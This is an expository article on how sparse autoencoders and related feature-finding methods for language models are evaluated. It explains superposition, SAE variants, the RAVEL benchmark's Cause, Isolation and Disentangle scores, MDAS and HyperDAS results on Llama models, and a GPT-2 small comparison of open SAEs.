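# Benchmarks for sparse autoencoders and other feature-finding methods: RAVEL, SAEBench and what their scores show

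## What sparse autoencoders are and why scoring them is hard

A sparse autoencoder (SAE) is a small neural network that rewrites the internal activity of a larger one as a sum of a few parts, in the hope that each part stands for one concept. The method belongs to mechanistic interpretability, the study of how trained networks compute their outputs. It caught on for language models in 2023, when *Sparse Autoencoders Find Highly Interpretable Features in Language Models* (Cunningham, Ewart and colleagues, 2023) and *Towards Monosemanticity* (Bricken, Templeton and colleagues, 2023) used it to break the activity of small models into units that a person could often describe in a phrase. Three years later, *Sparse Autoencoders for Mechanistic Interpretability in NLP* (Lamsiyah, Danilov and colleagues, 2026) surveyed 138 studies.

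Researchers later built benchmarks for SAEs because an SAE can do very well on its training objective without finding the concepts that the language model uses. RAVEL (2024) scores whether a method can edit one fact about an entity without changing the others. *SAEBench* (Karvonen, Rager and colleagues, 2025) evaluates SAEs on eight metrics.

### Activations, neurons and superposition

A transformer, the usual kind of language model, cuts text into tokens (words or pieces of words) and carries one vector of numbers per token through a stack of layers. Gemma-2-2B, a small open model from Google that SAE researchers use a great deal, has 26 layers and 2,304 numbers per token. Each layer contains an attention block, which brings in information from earlier tokens, and a feed-forward block (or MLP), which works on each token's vector separately. Both blocks add their output to the vector and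 leave what was there in place. Apart from some rescaling, the update that *Locate, Steer, and Improve* (2026) gives for one layer is

x′ = x + attention(x), then x″ = x′ + MLP(x′)

so the vector is a running total of everything that earlier blocks have contributed. This running total is the residual stream, a view of the transformer that goes back to Elhage, Nanda and colleagues (2021), in *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits*. An activation, from here on, means the vector of numbers that a model computes at one layer and one token, whether in the residual stream or inside a block.

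There is no reason to expect each number in a residual stream activation to stand for one thing. *Toy Models of Superposition* (Elhage, Hume and colleagues, 2022) points out that one could rotate the whole space and undo the rotation in the weights that read from it, and the model would behave exactly as before although every coordinate had changed. The coordinates inside the MLP, called neurons, do have a special status, because a nonlinear function acts on each of them separately. But most neurons in language models do not correspond to single concepts either. Bricken and colleagues describe one that fires on academic citations, English dialogue, HTTP requests and Korean text, an example of what is called polysemanticity.

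The superposition hypothesis offers an explanation. A feature here means a direction in activation space that represents one concept. In n dimensions, at most n directions can be exactly perpendicular to each other, but the number of nearly perpendicular directions grows exponentially with n. A network could therefore store far more features than it has dimensions, with some interference between them. When one feature is present, others whose directions overlap with it look slightly present too. If most features are absent most of the time, this interference is rare and does little harm.

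Elhage and colleagues showed this happening in a toy network that had to represent five features of unequal importance in two dimensions. When all the features were usually present, the trained network kept the two most important and dropped the other three. When each feature was absent 80% of the time, it kept four, arranged in two pairs, with the features in each pair pointing in opposite directions. At 90%, it kept all five, arranged as a pentagon. They wrote that it was very unclear how much of this carries over to real language models.

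Superposition is probably not the only reason neurons mix concepts. Bricken and colleagues describe a case with a single on-off neuron and four equally common contexts that never occur together, each with its own correct next token. If the neuron fires in only one context, the average prediction loss is ¾ ln 3, about 0.8. If it fires in two, the loss is ln 2, about 0.7. So training can favour a neuron that mixes concepts even when nothing forces features to share space.

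### The basic autoencoder

If an activation really is a sum of a few feature directions drawn from a large stock, one can try to learn the stock from activations alone. Mathematicians know this problem as sparse dictionary learning, and an SAE is a cheap way of attacking it. For an activation x the basic version computes

z = ReLU(Ex + b) (encoder)

x̂ = Dz + c (decoder)

and training adjusts the matrices E and D and the offsets b and c to minimise

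‖x − x̂‖² + λ‖z‖₁

over millions or billions of activations. The vector z is much longer than x, often by a factor of 8 to 32. Each of its entries belongs to one latent, and the matching column of D is that latent's direction. ReLU turns negative numbers into zero. The first term of the loss is the reconstruction error; the second, the L1 penalty, is the sum of the entries of z times a constant λ that sets how hard training pushes towards sparse codes. Nobody supplies labels. The columns of D usually have to keep length one, since otherwise training could shrink z and lengthen the columns to dodge the penalty.

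A made-up example with two dimensions and four latents shows the steps. Let the activation be x = (2.2, 1.6), let the four directions be (1, 0), (0.6, 0.8), (−1, 0) and (0, −1), and let c be zero. Give the encoder the rows (1, −0.75), (0, 1.25), (−1, 0) and (0, −1), with an offset of −0.1 each. Before the ReLU the latents stand at 0.9, 1.9, −2.3 and −1.7, and after it at 0.9, 1.9, 0 and 0. The decoder then returns

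0.9 × (1, 0) + 1.9 × (0.6, 0.8) = (2.04, 1.52)

which is close to x but a little short. With λ = 0.4 the loss is 0.032 + 0.4 × 2.8 = 1.152. An exact reconstruction would need latents of 1 and 2 and would cost 0 + 0.4 × 3 = 1.2, which is worse. The L1 penalty thus pays for itself by shrinking every value, a known fault that several later designs set out to cure.

Two latents are active here. The L0 of an SAE is the average number of active latents per token, so a low L0 means a sparse code. A latent is a unit of the autoencoder, while a feature is something in the language model, although many papers don't distinguish the two terms. Benchmarks are meant to test whether a given latent matches a feature.

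The variants that matter most for the benchmarks differ mainly in how they enforce sparsity:

- The ReLU SAE is the version above, with its L1 penalty.
- TopK, which Gao, Dupré la Tour and colleagues (2024), in *Scaling and evaluating sparse autoencoders*, brought to language models, keeps the k largest latents for each token and zeroes the rest, so it needs no penalty.
- BatchTopK, from Bussmann, Leask and Nanda (2024), in *BatchTopK Sparse Autoencoders*, keeps k latents per token on average over a batch, so some tokens get one and others more than 80.
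- JumpReLU, from Rajamanoharan, Lieberum and colleagues (2024), in *Jumping Ahead*, gives each latent its own learned threshold, passes values above it unchanged, and penalises L0 directly.
- The Matryoshka SAE, from Bussmann, Nabeshima and colleagues (2025), in *Learning Multi-Level Features with Matryoshka Sparse Autoencoders*, trains nested dictionaries: the first few latents must reconstruct the activation alone, then a larger set that includes them, and so on.

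The Matryoshka design is meant to address feature splitting, in which a concept that one latent covers in a small dictionary is split among several narrower latents in a larger one. Bricken and colleagues observed this with base64, a way of writing binary data as text. Their dictionary of 512 latents had one for base64. The dictionary of 4,096 had three, of which one favoured letters, another digits and the third strings that encode ordinary text. The dictionary of 16,384 had many more.

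Bricken and colleagues largely interpreted splitting as finer resolution, but Bussmann and colleagues, in the Matryoshka paper, treat it more as a problem. If "punctuation mark" splits into latents for commas, periods and question marks, the dictionary lacks the general concept, which the model may well use. Sparsity favours this outcome because a comma latent that includes the punctuation direction can represent a comma with one active latent instead of two. For the same reason, an SAE may learn a single latent for "red triangle" where the model represents colour and shape separately, or a narrow latent may keep a general one from activating on certain words (feature absorption). Bussmann and colleagues also cite a finding that when the dictionary doubles in size, only about a third of the latents in the larger dictionary represent new concepts.

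### No answer key

An SAE can't be scored against a held-out set of right answers, as most machine learning systems can, because nobody has a list of a language model's true features. Bricken and colleagues looked for a single number that would measure whether their autoencoder was working. They tried the total information in the code and the leftover error, but it did not track how interpretable the latents looked. They ended up combining reconstruction error, how often latents fire, toy models with known features, and reading the latents by eye.

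Researchers mostly settled on scoring sparse autoencoders by how well they reconstruct a model's activations at a given sparsity. For a fixed dictionary size, fewer active latents mean worse reconstruction, so researchers plot error against L0, the average number of active latents, and prefer the method with lower error at the same L0. The case for TopK, BatchTopK and JumpReLU rested largely on such plots.

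Even as a measure of fidelity, the plot is less reliable than it looks. Another test is to replace the model's activations with the reconstruction and measure how much worse the model predicts text, and the two tests do not always agree. On Gemma-2-2B, Bussmann and colleagues found that BatchTopK reconstructed activations better than JumpReLU at all three sparsity levels they tried, but it harmed the model's predictions less only at the sparsest. The scale used to report this harm can also make it look small. When Gao and colleagues substituted the output of a 16-million-latent SAE into GPT-4, it scored 98.2% on the usual scale, where setting the activation to zero scores 0%. Yet the patched model predicted text only about as well as a model trained with a tenth of GPT-4's compute.

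A worse problem, which Gao and colleagues note in a footnote, is that a dictionary could score perfectly without explaining anything. If it were so large that it had a latent for every activation the model could produce, it would need only one latent to reconstruct each input. Its L0 would be 1 and its error zero, the best possible point on the plot. But it would only list inputs, without showing what two sentences share or which part of an activation carries tense or topic. No real SAE comes near this limit, but feature splitting is a step towards it, so a better curve alone doesn't show whether the decomposition is better or the dictionary is just a longer list of inputs.

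Earlier research on "disentangled" representations of images ran into a similar problem. In a disentangled representation, each coordinate follows a single underlying factor, such as an object's shape or position. In *Challenging Common Assumptions in the Unsupervised Learning of Disentangled Representations*, Locatello, Bauer and colleagues (2018) proved that no method can learn such representations from unlabelled data without extra assumptions about both the models and the data. For example, if two independent, normally distributed factors have equal spread, rotating the pair by 45 degrees leaves the cloud of points looking the same, although each new coordinate mixes both factors. They also trained more than 12,000 models and could not pick out the good ones without labels. The theorem does not rule out SAEs, because they add the assumption that features are sparse directions. But their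 success depends on whether that assumption fits language models, and low reconstruction error is weak evidence that it does.

### Three aims of measurement

There is no known set of correct features to compare against, so benchmarks test for things a good set of features should make possible. Most tests are meant to measure disentanglement, localisation or usefulness, and a method can do well on one of these and badly on another.

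Disentanglement means that an edit can change one concept without changing the others. If an edit makes a model place Paris in Japan, the model should still give French as the language spoken in Paris.

Localisation means finding where the model holds a concept. Cunningham and colleagues tested it on sentences in which Alice and Bob go to a store and Alice gives a snack to someone, so that the natural next word is "Bob". They ran the model on a variant with "Vanessa" in Bob's place, recorded the latents, and copied them one by one into the run on the original sentence. They needed to copy fewer latents than principal components (the directions along which activations vary most) to bring the model's predictions equally close to those for the variant. This is decent evidence that the latents localise the concept more tightly, but a successful edit can mislead. Lamsiyah and colleagues discuss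 a direction with two parts: one that correlates with the concept but has no effect on the output, and one that affects the output but is normally dormant. Patching along this direction changes the answer through a route that the model does not ordinarily use. The opposite error also occurs, because deleting a feature that the model does use may have no effect if the model has a spare pathway.

Features are useful if they help someone detect or change a behaviour, so their usefulness depends on the task. The survey gives the example of the language a text is written in. Someone steering a model to answer in Italian wants to strengthen that information, while someone building a search engine across languages wants to remove it. Usefulness is also the weakest evidence of how the model itself works, because a latent can be good for controlling the model even if the explanation of what it does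 inside the model is wrong.

### Baselines, skylines and controls

A score of 0.7 means little without a baseline, a simple method that the new one ought to beat. When Cunningham and colleagues tested how well a written description of each latent predicted where it fires, they ran the same test on single coordinates, random directions, principal components and independent components (directions chosen to be statistically independent). The SAE scored clearly higher in the early layers of a small model. By layer 4 it was level with independent components, and in the last layer it had almost no advantage.

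A skyline is a supervised method that shows how high a score is attainable. Editing tests usually use distributed alignment search (DAS), which learns from labelled examples of the desired change which subspace of the activation to swap between two inputs. DAS trains on the same thing that the test scores, so a lower score doesn't by itself mean that an SAE is bad. But if DAS does well where an SAE fails, the concept could have been edited, and the problem is in the SAE. For someone who already has the labels and only wants to make the edit, DAS is an alternative to the SAE, so it serves as a baseline.

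A control is a deliberately broken method that should fail a test, so if it scores well, something is wrong with the test. Bricken and colleagues shuffled the entries of each weight matrix in their language model, which destroys whatever the model had learned, and trained an SAE on the shuffled model. They read the latents themselves and found that many fired on a single token such as "span" or "file", while the others made little sense to them. They took this as a sign that their original latents reflected something the model had learned.

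## RAVEL: changing one attribute of an entity and no other

A language model that can correctly complete both "Paris is in the continent of" and "People in Paris speak" must carry information about the continent and the language somewhere in its activations. *RAVEL* (Huang, Wu and colleagues, 2024) tests disentanglement using facts like these that the model can recall, so it needs no list of the model's true features. Suppose someone claims to have found the part of an activation that stands for the continent. To test this, one replaces that part with its value for Tokyo and lets the model continue. If the claim is right, the model now completes the first prompt with "Asia" but still completes the second with "French".

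RAVEL is short for Resolving Attribute–Value Entanglements in Language Models. Huang and colleagues used it to compare seven methods, one of them an SAE, on Llama2-7B. This open model from Meta has 32 layers and 4,096 numbers per activation. *SAEBench* later included a version of the benchmark, and *Can LLMs Faithfully Solve Ontology Engineering Tasks?* (2026) still uses all three of RAVEL's scores.

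### Entities, attributes and prompts

The data cover five types of entity and 23 attributes.

| Entity type | Entities | Prompt templates | Attributes |
|---|---|---|---|
| City | 3,552 | 150 | continent, country, language, time zone, latitude, longitude |
| Nobel laureate | 928 | 100 | field, year of the award, year and country of birth, gender |
| Verb | 986 | 60 | definition, pronunciation, past tense, third-person singular |
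| Physical object | 563 | 60 | colour, size, texture, biological category |
| Occupation | 799 | 50 | duty, industry, work location, gender bias |

Huang and colleagues chose attributes that are related in different ways. A city's country determines its continent, but not the reverse. Its time zone is a strong clue to its country but doesn't determine it. Latitude and longitude are mostly unrelated, but both are numbers of the same kind. The attributes also differ in how many values they can take. The data contain 6 continents and 158 countries, while each of the 986 verbs has its own past tense.

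Attribute prompts call for one attribute of an entity, as in "Paris is in the continent of". Some are plain sentences and others are fragments of JSON that end where the value should come. Many begin with a solved example for another entity. Entity prompts, which come from Wikipedia, mention an entity without calling for any of its attributes, as in "Tokyo is a large city".

Researchers can tell whether an edit changed or spared a fact only if the model gave that fact correctly before the edit. For each model, they therefore keep only the entities and templates on which it does best. For Llama2-7B, this left 2,800 entities, including 800 cities with 90 templates, and the model answered 94% to 97% of the remaining prompts correctly, depending on the entity type. The matching is somewhat lenient, so a latitude within two degrees of the truth counts as correct. Because of the filter, the results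 cover only facts that the model reliably gets right, and might not carry over to facts it gets right only some of the time.

RAVEL divides its data into training, development and test sets in two ways. The Entity split tests a method on entities (such as cities, verbs or laureates) that are not in the training set, using templates that are. The Context split uses entities from the training set with new templates.

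The Entity split is the harder test of whether what a method has found generalises. Huang and colleagues trained linear classifiers to predict each attribute from layer 7 activations. With familiar entities in new templates, the classifiers were at least 99% accurate on every attribute. With unseen entities, accuracy was still 96% for a city's continent but fell to 13% for its longitude and to zero for a verb's past tense. A classifier with 4,096 inputs can apparently memorise Toronto's longitude even if no direction in the activations represents longitude in general. A feature-finding method could score well on the Context split by memorising entities in the same way.

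### One interchange intervention, step by step

An interchange intervention runs a model on one input, the base, while setting a chosen feature to the value it takes on another input, the source. For example, the base could be "Paris is in the continent of" and the source could be "Tokyo is a large city".

1. Run the model on the source and record the activation at the last token of "Tokyo" in some layer, say layer 16.
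2. Run the model on the base as far as the same layer, and take the activation at the last token of the city's name. Llama2-7B splits "Paris" so that this token is "is".
3. Apply a featurizer to both activations. A featurizer is any map from an activation to new coordinates in which one looks for concepts, such as an SAE or a rotation.
4. In the coordinates for Paris, overwrite those that supposedly stand for the continent with Tokyo's values, and leave the others alone.
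5. Undo the featurizer, put the resulting activation back into the base run, and let the remaining layers finish.
6. Compare the model's next word with "Asia".

In an example of step 4 with invented numbers, the featurizer turns the activation for Paris into (2, 5, −1) and the one for Tokyo into (−3, 1, 4), and the first coordinate represents the continent. Replacing Paris's first coordinate with Tokyo's gives (−3, 5, −1).

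The test then applies the same edit while the model completes "People in Paris speak", and this time the answer should still be "French". If the model switches to "Japanese", the supposed continent feature also encodes the language, or perhaps the city's whole identity.

The source text doesn't have to mention the attribute. In an example from the *RAVEL* code repository, the base prompt asks which country Tokyo is in, and the source is Wikipedia text that ends "in what is now southern Vancouver". The natural next word after the source is "Island", but the right answer after the edit is "Canada". To succeed, a method therefore has to transfer information about Vancouver itself rather than copy the word the model was about to produce.

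Huang and colleagues prefer interchange to arbitrary edits because most values one could write into an activation never occur on real inputs, and a model's reaction to them may be weak evidence of how it normally works. Interchange only partly avoids this problem. Each coordinate takes a value from a real input, but the combination may be new to the model, since no ordinary text about Paris places it in Asia.

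### Cause, Isolation and Disentangle

Write E for the base entity, E′ for the source entity, and A for the target attribute, whose feature the intervention swaps. The benchmark defines

Cause(A) = share of prompts about A on which the edited model gives the value of A for E′

Isolation(A) = share of prompts about another attribute on which the edited model still gives the value for E, averaged over the other attributes

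Disentangle(A) = ½ × [Cause(A) + Isolation(A)]

The score for an entity type is the average of Disentangle over its attributes, and the headline figure averages the five types.

Disentangle can hide one badly entangled pair of attributes because it relies on averages. Suppose a method finds a feature for a city's continent, and 130 of 200 edits on continent prompts produce the source city's continent, so Cause is 0.65. Suppose also that, out of 100 edited prompts for each other attribute, the answer stays the same in 80 for country, 90 for language, 95 for latitude, 95 for longitude and 40 for time zone. Isolation is the average of these five rates, 0.80, and Disentangle is 0.725. The edit changes the time zone answer in 60 of 100 prompts, yet preserving that answer every time would raise Disentangle by only 0.06.

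An intervention that does nothing scores 0.5. The model still says that Paris is in Europe, so Cause is 0, and it still answers everything else correctly, so Isolation is 1. A score of 0.725 is therefore 0.225 better than doing nothing. On Llama2-7B, doing nothing would score about 0.48 if the test counts the few mistakes that remain after filtering.

Replacing the whole activation is the opposite extreme. If it turned Paris completely into Tokyo, Cause would be 1 and Isolation close to 0, for a score of about 0.5 again. Huang and colleagues got 40.5% on the Entity split and 39.5% on the Context split with this method. Cause and Isolation therefore added up to about 80%, so even if Isolation was 0, the swap failed at least about a fifth of the time. Later tokens had probably already picked up information about Paris in earlier layers, and the edit could not remove it.

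The RAVEL paper's results table includes a baseline for replacing everything but none for doing nothing, which makes the scores look better than they are. In the appendix, one method's edit for the size of an object comes close to doing nothing. It changed the size 2.0% of the time and left the other attributes intact 98.0% of the time, yet it scored 50.0%, the average of the two.

Later work shows that this floor matters. *Programmable Semantic Interventions* (Muratore and Mathis, 2026) reports scores for untrained random subspaces on a later version of RAVEL with three city attributes and two models. Averaged over layers, these subspaces scored between 50% and 62%, and they beat replacing the whole activation in all six combinations of attribute and model. Scores were highest for continent, probably because two cities are often on the same continent, in which case the swap doesn't change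 the right answer. Pairs that share a value must be rare in the original data for at least some attributes. Object size has only four possible values, and an edit that changed almost nothing would have scored far above 2.0% on Cause if the base and source had often had the same value.

### How each method picks what to swap

All seven methods work on the residual stream at the last token of the entity's name. They differ in their featurizer, how they select the coordinates that belong to an attribute, and what they learn from.

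Principal component analysis (PCA) rotates the activations so that the new axes are the principal components. It uses no labels, so it doesn't identify which components relate to which attribute. To select the components for an attribute, Huang and colleagues trained a linear classifier to predict the attribute from the components, with an L1 penalty that pushes most weights to zero. They then swapped the components whose weights stayed large.

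They handled the SAE in the same way. It was a ReLU autoencoder with 16,384 latents, four times the length of the activation, and a linear classifier chose which latents to swap. Two features of this set-up put the SAE at a disadvantage. Its decoder only approximates the original activation, so the edit also introduces reconstruction error, whereas a rotation can be undone almost exactly. The training set was also tiny by the usual standards, with one activation from each of 100,000 Wikipedia sentences per entity type, or about six examples per latent.

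The relaxed linear adversarial probe trains two learners against each other. A linear classifier tries to predict the attribute from the activation after a small subspace has been erased, and the second learner chooses that subspace to make the classifier fail. The resulting subspace contains what a linear classifier needs to predict the attribute. Training doesn't use the model's own output, so the model itself may use a different subspace.

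Differential binary masking does train on the model's output. It learns one number mᵢ for each coordinate i of the activation, and during training it mixes base and source:

newᵢ = (1 − sᵢ) × baseᵢ + sᵢ × sourceᵢ, with sᵢ = σ(mᵢ / T)

The function σ maps any number to a value between 0 and 1. As training lowers the temperature T, each sᵢ moves towards 0 (keep) or 1 (swap), and a penalty discourages swapping many coordinates. The result is a binary mask that keeps or swaps each coordinate. Its weakness is that it can only choose among the existing coordinates, which have no special meaning in the residual stream, for the reason Elhage and colleagues gave.

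Distributed alignment search (DAS) removes that restriction by learning the rotation as well. *Finding Alignments Between Interpretable Causal Variables and Distributed Neural Representations* (Geiger, Wu and colleagues, 2023) introduced DAS and used a small network to show why learning the rotation helps. The network takes two inputs, each 0 or 1, and should answer "true" only if both are 1. Its first layer rotates the pair of inputs by 20 degrees. Its second layer adds the two results and subtracts 1.8, and the network answers "true" if the total is positive.

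For the inputs (0, 1), the two hidden neurons are −0.34 and 0.94, and the total, their sum minus 1.8, is −1.2. For (1, 1), they are 0.60 and 1.28, and the total is 0.08. Suppose we try to change the first input from 0 to 1 inside the network by copying the first neuron's value from the second run into the first. The total becomes 0.60 + 0.94 − 1.8 = −0.26, which still means "false", although both inputs should now count as 1. The swap fails because each neuron mixes the two inputs. Rotating the hidden pair back by 20 degrees makes the first coordinate equal to the first input, and swapping that coordinate gives the right answer.

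In a language model nobody knows the angle in advance, so DAS finds the subspace by gradient descent. Let W be a matrix whose k rows have length one and are perpendicular to each other. The intervention is

new activation = base + WᵀW (source − base)

which moves the base to the source's position within the k-dimensional subspace and leaves everything perpendicular to it unchanged. The language model's weights stay frozen, and training adjusts only W, to minimise

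L_Cause = −log (probability that the edited model gives the attribute's value for E′)

Nothing in this loss discourages DAS from changing other attributes. Huang and colleagues therefore added a second part and called the result multi-task DAS, or MDAS. For every other attribute, L_Iso is the negative log probability that the edited model still gives the old value, and the full loss is

L = L_Cause + average of L_Iso over the other attributes

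The two terms in MDAS's loss match the two halves of the Disentangle score, so MDAS trains on a smooth version of the quantity the benchmark reports. The RAVEL paper extended binary masking in the same way.

### Scores on Llama2-7B

The detailed results come from edits in layer 16 for city attributes and in layer 7 for all other attributes. The Cause and Isolation columns in the table below show averages of the appendix's figures over the five entity types. All numbers are percentages.

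| Method | Trained or selected with | Disentangle, Entity | Disentangle, Context | Cause, Entity | Isolation, Entity |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Whole activation | nothing | 40.5 | 39.5 | – | – |
| PCA | attribute labels, for selection only | 39.5 | 39.1 | 53.1 | 25.8 |
| SAE | attribute labels, for selection only | 48.6 | 46.8 | 29.2 | 67.9 |
| Adversarial probe | attribute labels | 48.8 | 50.9 | 38.3 | 59.4 |
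| Binary mask | edited outputs | 52.2 | 49.8 | 43.3 | 61.0 |
| Multi-task binary mask | edited outputs | 53.7 | 53.9 | 46.8 | 60.7 |
| DAS | edited outputs | 56.5 | 57.3 | 47.7 | 65.2 |
| MDAS | edited outputs | 60.1 | 65.6 | 32.5 | 87.8 |

Leaving the model unchanged scores 50%. The SAE and the adversarial probe scored about the same, and PCA scored clearly lower. For most attributes, PCA did best when it swapped as many components as the settings allowed, which explains why it scored the same as replacing the whole activation. The binary mask beat the 50% baseline by two points on one split and matched it on the other. DAS beat it by about seven points, and MDAS by between ten and sixteen. Each figure comes from a single test run, so a gap of a few tenths of a point, like the one between the SAE and the probe on the Entity split, is not meaningful.

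The SAE failed in two different ways that its average score doesn't show. Its edit for a city's language left the other attributes intact 91.8% of the time but changed the language only 5.0% of the time. Its edit for an object's size was similar, at 95.0% and 3.0%. Its edit for a verb's past tense produced the source verb's past tense 87.3% of the time but preserved the other attributes only 15.4% of the time, so it more or less swapped one verb for another. All three scores are near 50%. The SAE did better on a few attributes, such as a city's country (55.2%) and an object's texture (62.2%), though texture has only two values, hard and soft.

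The main difficulty was probably finding latents that held the target attribute and little else, rather than reconstruction error. Some SAE edits preserved the other attributes of cities, verbs and objects more than 93% of the time, which would be impossible if the decoder's approximate copy had badly damaged the model's information about them. The experiment cannot show whether the SAE lacked such specific latents or the classifier picked the wrong ones, which can happen because latents that help predict an attribute are not always the ones the model uses to answer.

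MDAS led on the Entity split entirely because of its Isolation score, which was 87.8% compared with 65.2% for DAS. Its Cause score was lower than that of DAS, at 32.5% compared with 47.7%, so the best method in the comparison changed the target attribute only about a third of the time for unseen entities. On the Context split, its Cause score was higher, at about 48%.

MDAS did best on cities. On unseen cities it scored 73.4%, the average of its Cause score of 57.1% and its Isolation score of 89.8%, while the SAE scored 52.8%. On unseen verbs MDAS scored 49.5%. It changed the past tense in 1.2% of cases, while DAS changed it in 92.0% but kept the other attributes in only 11.9%. Neither method had found a feature for the past tense that was separate from the verb. The headline average of 60.1% covers both cities and verbs, and it is much stronger evidence that MDAS can isolate a city's continent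 than that it can isolate attributes in general.

The balance between Cause and Isolation depends largely on how many coordinates a method swaps. As Huang and colleagues enlarged the feature from about 1% to about 50% of the available dimensions, Cause generally rose and Isolation fell. They stress that MDAS can score well with a subspace of only 4% of the activation's dimensions. For most attributes, however, DAS and MDAS scored highest with 512 or 2,048 dimensions, and 2,048 is half of the activation. A successful edit of that size is some evidence that the attributes can be separated, but it shows only roughly where the attribute is encoded.

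### Attributes that stayed entangled

Swapping the DAS feature for almost any attribute of a city also tended to change its continent and time zone. Swapping the continent feature changed the time zone 62% of the time. This is partly due to the format of time zones in the data. "Europe/Paris" begins with the name of the continent, so if a swap really makes the model place Paris in Asia, the start of its time zone answer can reasonably change too. MDAS removed most of these side effects.

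Even MDAS failed to separate country from language, or latitude from longitude. Editing one attribute in either pair kept changing the other. Language and continent, however, could be separated. All five supervised methods had trouble with the same pairs, and Huang and colleagues take this as a sign that the attributes are entangled in the model. The methods' different training objectives give this interpretation some support. But all five swapped linear subspaces or sets of coordinates at the same token, so a shared weakness could produce the same pattern.

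The two pairs may well have different causes. Country and language are related, and a model could work out the language from the country. Latitude and longitude are hardly related, but both call for a number. *HyperDAS* (Sun, Huang and colleagues, 2025) provides similar evidence on this second pair, using a different method that learned very similar subspaces for the two in the newer Llama3-8B. These models may keep a place's coordinates together and separate them only when a prompt calls for one, though neither experiment tested this directly.

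Related attributes also make it unclear what the benchmark should reward. If an edit moves Paris to Japan, Isolation requires the model to keep saying that Paris is in Europe. If the model works out the continent from the country, even a perfect country feature would change the continent too, and the benchmark would penalize it. If the model instead looks up the two facts separately, the same side effect would be a real flaw in the feature, but the score does not distinguish the two cases.

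Disentanglement also depended on the layer. Huang and colleagues tracked MDAS's country feature across the model's layers, testing it on unseen cities. In the earliest layers the feature did not generalise, and Cause was low. Cause was fairly high from layer 8 on, but Isolation at layer 8 was only about 0.5, so about half of the edits to the country also damaged something else. By layer 16 Isolation had risen to 0.8, and Disentangle reached its peak. A plausible explanation is that the early layers mainly identify which city the text is about, and later layers add its attributes in forms that are easier to separate. Newer models from the same family show a peak at a similar depth. Sun and colleagues found it around layer 15 of Llama3-8B, and *Bucketing the Good Apples* (2026) settled on layer 14 of Llama-3.1-8B for the language of a city. A method tested only at layer 8 may therefore score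 poorly largely because of the layer.

### The method or the model

Nobody knows the highest score that a given model allows. If Llama2-7B doesn't represent country and language separately, no faithful method can separate them, and a low score accurately reflects the model. Huang and colleagues acknowledge that there may be no feature that scores 1 on both Cause and Isolation. They argue that one can still prefer the method that disentangles more, provided that both methods are faithful to the model.

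For unseen cities, MDAS scored about 21 points higher than the SAE with the same model, layer and token. Therefore, there are linear subspaces that separate city attributes to that degree, and the SAE with its classifier did not find them. For verbs, no method scored above 54% on either split, so the low SAE scores there could be due to the SAE, the model, or the choice of layer and token.

Later results suggest that the 2024 scores for verbs were not a general limit. Sun and colleagues ran MDAS on Llama3-8B, choosing the best layer between 10 and 15, and it scored about 77% on verbs. Their own method scored about 96%. Both the model and the layer had changed since the 2024 tests, so we can't tell which change mattered for MDAS.

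That method, HyperDAS, uses a second transformer that receives a written description of an attribute, chooses which tokens of the base and the source to pair, and constructs the subspace to swap. It averaged 84.7% over all five entity types, against 76.0% for MDAS. The gain is relevant to a limit that Huang and colleagues acknowledged, which is that they had looked only at the last token of each entity's name, although a model may spread an attribute over several tokens or layers. HyperDAS could use other tokens, and it used more than one 53% of the time. Huang and colleagues also acknowledged that they tested only one model. They encourage others to build a new RAVEL data set for each model they study, since another architecture or training process might favour other methods.

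Sun and colleagues acknowledge that, with this extra freedom, a sufficiently flexible method can score well by steering the model, without finding anything that was there before. In the simplest case, the second transformer could check whether the prompt asks about the target attribute, then swap the whole city if it does and leave the model alone if it doesn't. Cause and Isolation would both be high even though the method hadn't found a continent feature. To prevent this, Sun and colleagues hid the part of the base prompt that reveals the question.

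The researchers also found that HyperDAS could exploit fractional token weights during training. While it could still blend several tokens this way, three versions for the occupation data all scored about 94%. When the researchers then forced it to pair tokens one to one, the version with too strong a penalty on multiple pairings failed completely, and the version with no penalty did not hold its score either. Another variant shows why Cause and Isolation should be checked separately. A single HyperDAS model for all five entity types, constrained to treat base and source alike, averaged 54.8% even though it had learned to change almost nothing. Its Isolation was 95% or more, but its Cause was between 2% and 22%, depending on the entity type.

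Plain DAS and MDAS leave much less room for such tricks. They swap one fixed linear subspace at one fixed token, regardless of the prompt, and they are scored on entities or templates outside the training data. In early layers, MDAS found features that did not carry over to new cities, which indicates that the Entity split detects some false successes. It would not detect a subspace that generalises well but changes the answer through a mechanism the model does not normally use, an objection Muratore and Mathis also mention.

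MDAS is a skyline, so its comparison with the SAE is uneven. DAS, MDAS and the binary masks train on interchange interventions, the same kind of edit that RAVEL scores, whereas the SAE trains without labels, which are used only afterwards, when the classifier picks latents. The SAE was also small and barely trained, so the ranking is weak evidence about whether SAEs can find the features a model uses. Better SAEs and better ways of selecting latents might score higher. *Are Sparse Autoencoder Benchmarks Reliable?* (Chanin, 2026) reports a Disentangle score of about 0.71 for one newer SAE on the *SAEBench* version of the test, although the language model and the procedure are both different.

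## How open sparse autoencoders score on RAVEL

The SAE in the original RAVEL comparison scored 48.6% on unseen entities, slightly worse than the unedited model. This may be because its dictionary lacked latents for single attributes, its imperfect reconstruction damaged information in the model's activations, or the linear classifier picked the wrong latents. Two later tests help distinguish between these explanations. Both used SAEs trained on far more text and picked latents with a binary mask trained on the edits themselves.

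### Forty cities in GPT-2 small

Chaudhary and Geiger (2024), in *Evaluating Open-Source Sparse Autoencoders on Disentangling Factual Knowledge in GPT-2 Small*, tried to change the country the model gives for a city without changing the continent, and vice versa. GPT-2 small is an OpenAI model from 2019 with 12 layers and 768 numbers per activation. It is weak at geography, so every prompt began with five solved examples. Chaudhary and Geiger kept only the 40 cities that had single-token names and whose country and continent the model predicted correctly. The 40 × 40 city pairs give 1,600 interventions per attribute, or 3,200 in all. They used 70% of these for training and 20% for testing.

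They compared four public SAEs: a TopK SAE from OpenAI, a standard ReLU SAE by the researcher Joseph Bloom, and two SAEs that Apollo Research, an AI safety organisation, trained "end to end". The first Apollo SAE learns to keep the model's final output unchanged when its reconstruction replaces the activation. The second also learns to keep the activations in later layers close to the originals.

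For each SAE, Chaudhary and Geiger learned one mask for country and one for continent. Training rewarded each mask both for changing the target attribute and for preserving the other. Their baseline was the same kind of mask trained on the raw coordinates of the residual stream, which they call neurons. Their skyline was DAS, with the rotation and the mask learned together. The table gives the results for changing the country, in percent. The last two columns show how often the model still named the right country when the unedited reconstruction replaced the activation.

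| Featurizer | Disentangle, layer 1 | Disentangle, layer 5 | Countries kept, layer 1 | Countries kept, layer 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Neurons | 71 | 73 | 100 | 100 |
| DAS | 94 | 94 | 100 | 100 |
| OpenAI SAE | 73 | 70 | 95 | 88 |
| Bloom SAE | 43 | 64 | 56 | 77 |
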